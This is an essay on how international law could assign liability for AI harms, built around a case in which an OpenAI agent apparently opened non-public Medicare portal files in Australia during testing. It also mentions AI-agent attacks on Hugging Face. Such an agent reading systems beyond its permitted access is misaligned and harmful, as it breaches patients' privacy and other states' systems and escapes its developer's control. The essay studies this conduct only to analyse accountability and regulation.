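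On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was told on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI's July statement on Hugging Face does not mention Medicare, perhaps because the company had not yet found the intrusion.

Suppose the agent read or copied the files but changed nothing, no American official knew at the time, and the United States answers for OpenAI. What Australia would have to prove then depends on which rule applies.

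| Rule | What Australia would have to show | Who holds the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state responsibility | The US government directed the act or later adopted it | The US government |
| Due diligence | The US government could have foreseen the risk and took no reasonable steps | The US government, and OpenAI for what it told officials |
| Article VI rule | The act broke the treaty, or the United States failed to license or supervise OpenAI | OpenAI for the act, public records for the licence |
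| Liability Convention rule | The agent caused damage as the treaty defines it | OpenAI for the cause, Australia for the damage |

Under the ordinary rules of state responsibility, Australia would lose a claim against the United States. Nothing public suggests that American officials directed the agent, and the US government has not adopted the agent's act as its own. The claim would be doubtful even if an American official had opened the files. No treaty generally forbids spying in peacetime, and governments disagree about whether breaking into another state's computers violates its sovereignty. France has said that it can, while Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law contained no specific rule to that effect.

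Under a due diligence standard, Australia would have to show that the American government itself had been careless. The best-known precedent involving a private company is the Trail Smelter arbitration, where fumes from a smelter in British Columbia damaged crops in Washington State. The tribunal held Canada liable, but it required "serious consequence" and clear and convincing evidence. Both requirements are hard to meet when the harm is a few opened files.

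It is also unsettled whether the duty covers computer intrusions. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but only as a voluntary norm. In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted draft articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. They would require governments to authorise such activities in advance, have the risks assessed and warn other states of an emergency without delay. These duties are close to what someone drafting AI rules would want, but the articles apply only to harm with physical consequences.

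The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised in 2011 that measures diligent enough at one time may stop being so as knowledge improves. On 18 June, officials in Washington could plausibly say they had not expected an AI company's agent to get into a foreign health system, but that became hard to claim after the Hugging Face reports. A similar intrusion in 2027 would therefore be a much stronger case than this one, especially if the United States still had no law requiring developers to report such incidents.

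California's SB 53 shows how an incident-reporting law can miss harm abroad. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer. An agent quietly reading files in another country might not qualify, and the reports go to California, not to the country affected.

The Chernobyl disaster suggests how much a treaty helps claimants. In 1986 fallout from the reactor contaminated farmland across Europe, and several governments compensated their own farmers. The Soviet Union had not joined either international convention on nuclear liability, and it paid other countries nothing. In 1981 it had paid Canada for a far smaller accident that a treaty covered.

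Under an Article VI rule, as Cheng reads it, the agent's act would count as an American act. Australia would then have to identify a rule that the act broke. The Outer Space Treaty contains several, such as the duty to avoid harmful contamination, but AI law has very few. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes a 2024 Council of Europe convention as the first binding international treaty on AI risks, but the convention's drafters deliberately kept its principles very general. Those principles concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Australia could not easily point to one that forbids opening another government's files.

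White's proposal for cyber operations, published by the Lieber Institute, has the same gap, because somebody would still have to define which operations count as harmful. An AI treaty could forbid AI systems to enter another party's government systems without permission. But if private acts count as state acts, a ban on intrusions by companies' AI agents would also bind intelligence agencies, and few governments would sign that because they spy on one another. If the treaty exempted official spying, a government could avoid a claim by saying that the agent had been working for it. The rule might still be useful, because a government would be embarrassed to say that about an intrusion into a health insurance portal.

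On Schmeichel's and Bartz's narrower readings, Australia could still complain that the United States had failed to supervise the developer. That case would be easy to make, since the United States has no law for licensing AI developers or monitoring their internal tests. Australia might obtain an apology and a promise to start supervising, but to get compensation it would have to show that the lack of supervision had caused a loss.

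Under Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state can owe compensation without having broken any rule. *Outer Space Liability for Damages* notes that the treaty leaves the relation between this liability and Article VI responsibility unclear. Absolute liability, as in the Liability Convention, seems the fairer choice for Australia, which had no part in OpenAI's test, just as Canadians had no part in the Soviet space programme.

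The Convention's definition of damage is the problem. Nobody died or fell ill, and the files were still there afterwards. Australia could try Canada's argument that a reasonable response to a threat is part of the damage. If officials had closed the portal and paid investigators to find out what the agent had taken, those costs would resemble the cost of the search in the Northwest Territories. But the radioactive land was unusable until it was cleaned, whereas a portal still works after an intruder has read its files. Patients whose records were copied would have lost privacy, which the Convention does not cover.

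Even a successful claim would be slow. If Australia had filed on the day of the disclosure, it could demand a Claims Commission in September 2027. The two governments could take six months to choose its members, and the Commission would have a year to decide, so an award might come as late as March 2029. The United States could decline to pay it unless it had agreed in advance to be bound.

The same rule would not help Hugging Face. It is an American company, and the Convention excludes the launching state's own nationals, so the best-documented attack by AI agents so far would produce no international claim. That is reasonable, since the company can sue in American courts. To cover foreign victims, a drafter would have to add unauthorised access to data to the definition of damage. A fixed sum for each record would be simplest, because nobody can put a price on the harm done when a stranger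 sees a medical file.

### Harm with no single incident

Each of the four rules starts from an event, but some of the most likely harms from AI involve no distinct event. Suppose ten million people in a country use the same chatbot, and its answers lead one in a hundred to vote differently in a referendum. That is 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close result. No voter could say with confidence that the chatbot was the reason, and the developer's logs would record the conversations but not how people voted. Persuading people is also normally legal. International law forbids one state to coerce another in its domestic affairs, but a chatbot does not coerce people by making an argument, whether the argument is good or bad.

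Individual small misuses are easier to prove but hardly worth a claim. If criminals used a hosted model to write scam messages and took €400 each from 50,000 people in 40 countries, the total loss would be €20 million, or an average of €500,000 per country. No foreign ministry would spend three years pursuing that amount. The victims' states would also have to show that the criminals could not have written equally good messages without the model, and in most scams they could have.

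Domestic courts have dealt with harm of this kind by using statistics. In 1998 American tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years. The states had sued over the cost of treating smokers in general, so they did not have to prove what had made any particular patient ill. But they had decades of medical research and internal company documents showing what the industry knew. Nothing comparable exists yet for persuasion by AI.

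Space law has the same weakness. Each of the 1,875 fragments from the Iridium collision makes its orbit slightly more dangerous for everyone, but creating debris does not by itself count as damage under the Liability Convention. A state can claim only when a piece hits something, and it then has to identify the piece. Regulators deal with the danger by attaching conditions to licences, as the FCC does for dead satellites.

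An AI regulator could work the same way. A licence could require the developer to report how many accounts it had closed for fraud and to test regularly how far its models shift people's opinions. If these figures exceeded a set level, the regulator would review the service before the developer could expand it. This would not compensate other governments, but it would give them figures to ask about.

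### Whether states already owe a duty

Druzin and colleagues think that governments must already act, without waiting for a new treaty. They start from the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, but most specialists would not put the probability at zero. The precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay preventive measures when the harm could be irreversible. Druzin and colleagues argue that it has become a general principle of international law. Combined with the right to life, which obliges governments to protect people as well as not to kill them, it would require every state to regulate AI development.

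A duty to regulate has an important advantage over the rules above. It applies before anything has happened and without proof of whose model caused the harm, whereas compensation is useless after a catastrophe. The International Court of Justice lent the idea some support in July 2025, when it advised that a state can breach its duties on climate change by failing to regulate private companies' emissions, and that the large number of polluters does not by itself excuse any one state.

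But the court could draw on several climate treaties and decades of agreed science. The authors accept that there is no scientific consensus on the danger from AI, and that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle. Human rights treaties also mainly protect people within a state's territory or jurisdiction. UN experts on civil and political rights think a state must also consider foreseeable threats to life abroad from activities on its territory, but the United States has long taken a narrower view of its obligations.

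Even if the argument succeeds, a duty to regulate does not specify what the regulation should contain, so a government could claim to meet it with the White House Accord. An argument about extinction also would not help the owners of some medical files. The argument is more useful as a reason for governments to negotiate than as a legal claim that one of them could win.

### Making the developer pay

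The other alternative would leave states mostly uninvolved. The developer would be directly liable to victims, without proof of fault, and would have to carry insurance. Nuclear power is regulated this way. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident regardless of who was careless, must hold insurance up to a set amount, and can normally be sued only in the courts of the country where the accident happened. Victims therefore know whom to sue and that there is money to collect.

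This would be a considerable improvement in the case of the Medicare files, because Australia could claim the cost of its investigation from OpenAI's insurer without accusing Washington of anything. An insurer also has reason to ask how a developer isolates its tests, and can charge more if the answers are poor. Making the developer pay puts the cost on the party best able to prevent the harm, since it knows far more about its agents than any official does. American courts usually enforce foreign judgments for compensation but not foreign fines, so a compensation claim is more practical for a small country than the penalties in its own law.

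It would not solve the problem of definition. The EU's new product rules cover death, injury, damaged property and the destruction or corruption of personal data, but not data that someone has merely copied. Europeans can claim for that under privacy law, and an international scheme would have to include something similar. Criminal law usually doesn't cover these cases, because offences of unauthorised access usually require a person who meant to do it. An AI agent is not a person, and its developer may not have intended the intrusion.

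Insurers set prices from past losses, and they have few AI losses to go on. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. A developer could also cause far more harm than it could pay for. Once the damage exceeds its assets and insurance cover, further harm costs it nothing, so liability does least to deter the worst accidents. The scheme also reaches only developers that a court can identify and bankrupt. Somebody who runs an open-weight model at home will have no policy, and making the model's publisher pay for everything strangers do with it would in practice ban publication.

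The United States covers large nuclear accidents by combining private insurance with a shared pool. Each plant buys about $500 million of insurance, and if the damage exceeds that, all the operators contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The same arrangement would suit the handful of companies that train frontier models. Each would then have a financial stake in the others' safety and might report a rival's careless testing before a regulator found it.

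An AI treaty must also settle who pays for losses that exceed the pool. The law on deep-sea mining leaves a gap here. A state sponsors each private mining company and must supervise it, but the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised in 2011 that the state is liable only for damage caused by its own failures. If the state was diligent and the company is bankrupt, the victims bear the loss, and the tribunal could only suggest a trust fund to cover it. An AI treaty could instead make the developer's home state pay the remainder, as the Liability Convention makes the launching state pay for the whole loss. The home state would then have good reason to check a developer's insurance before granting a licence, and to investigate incidents such as the developer's AI agents reading files in Australia.
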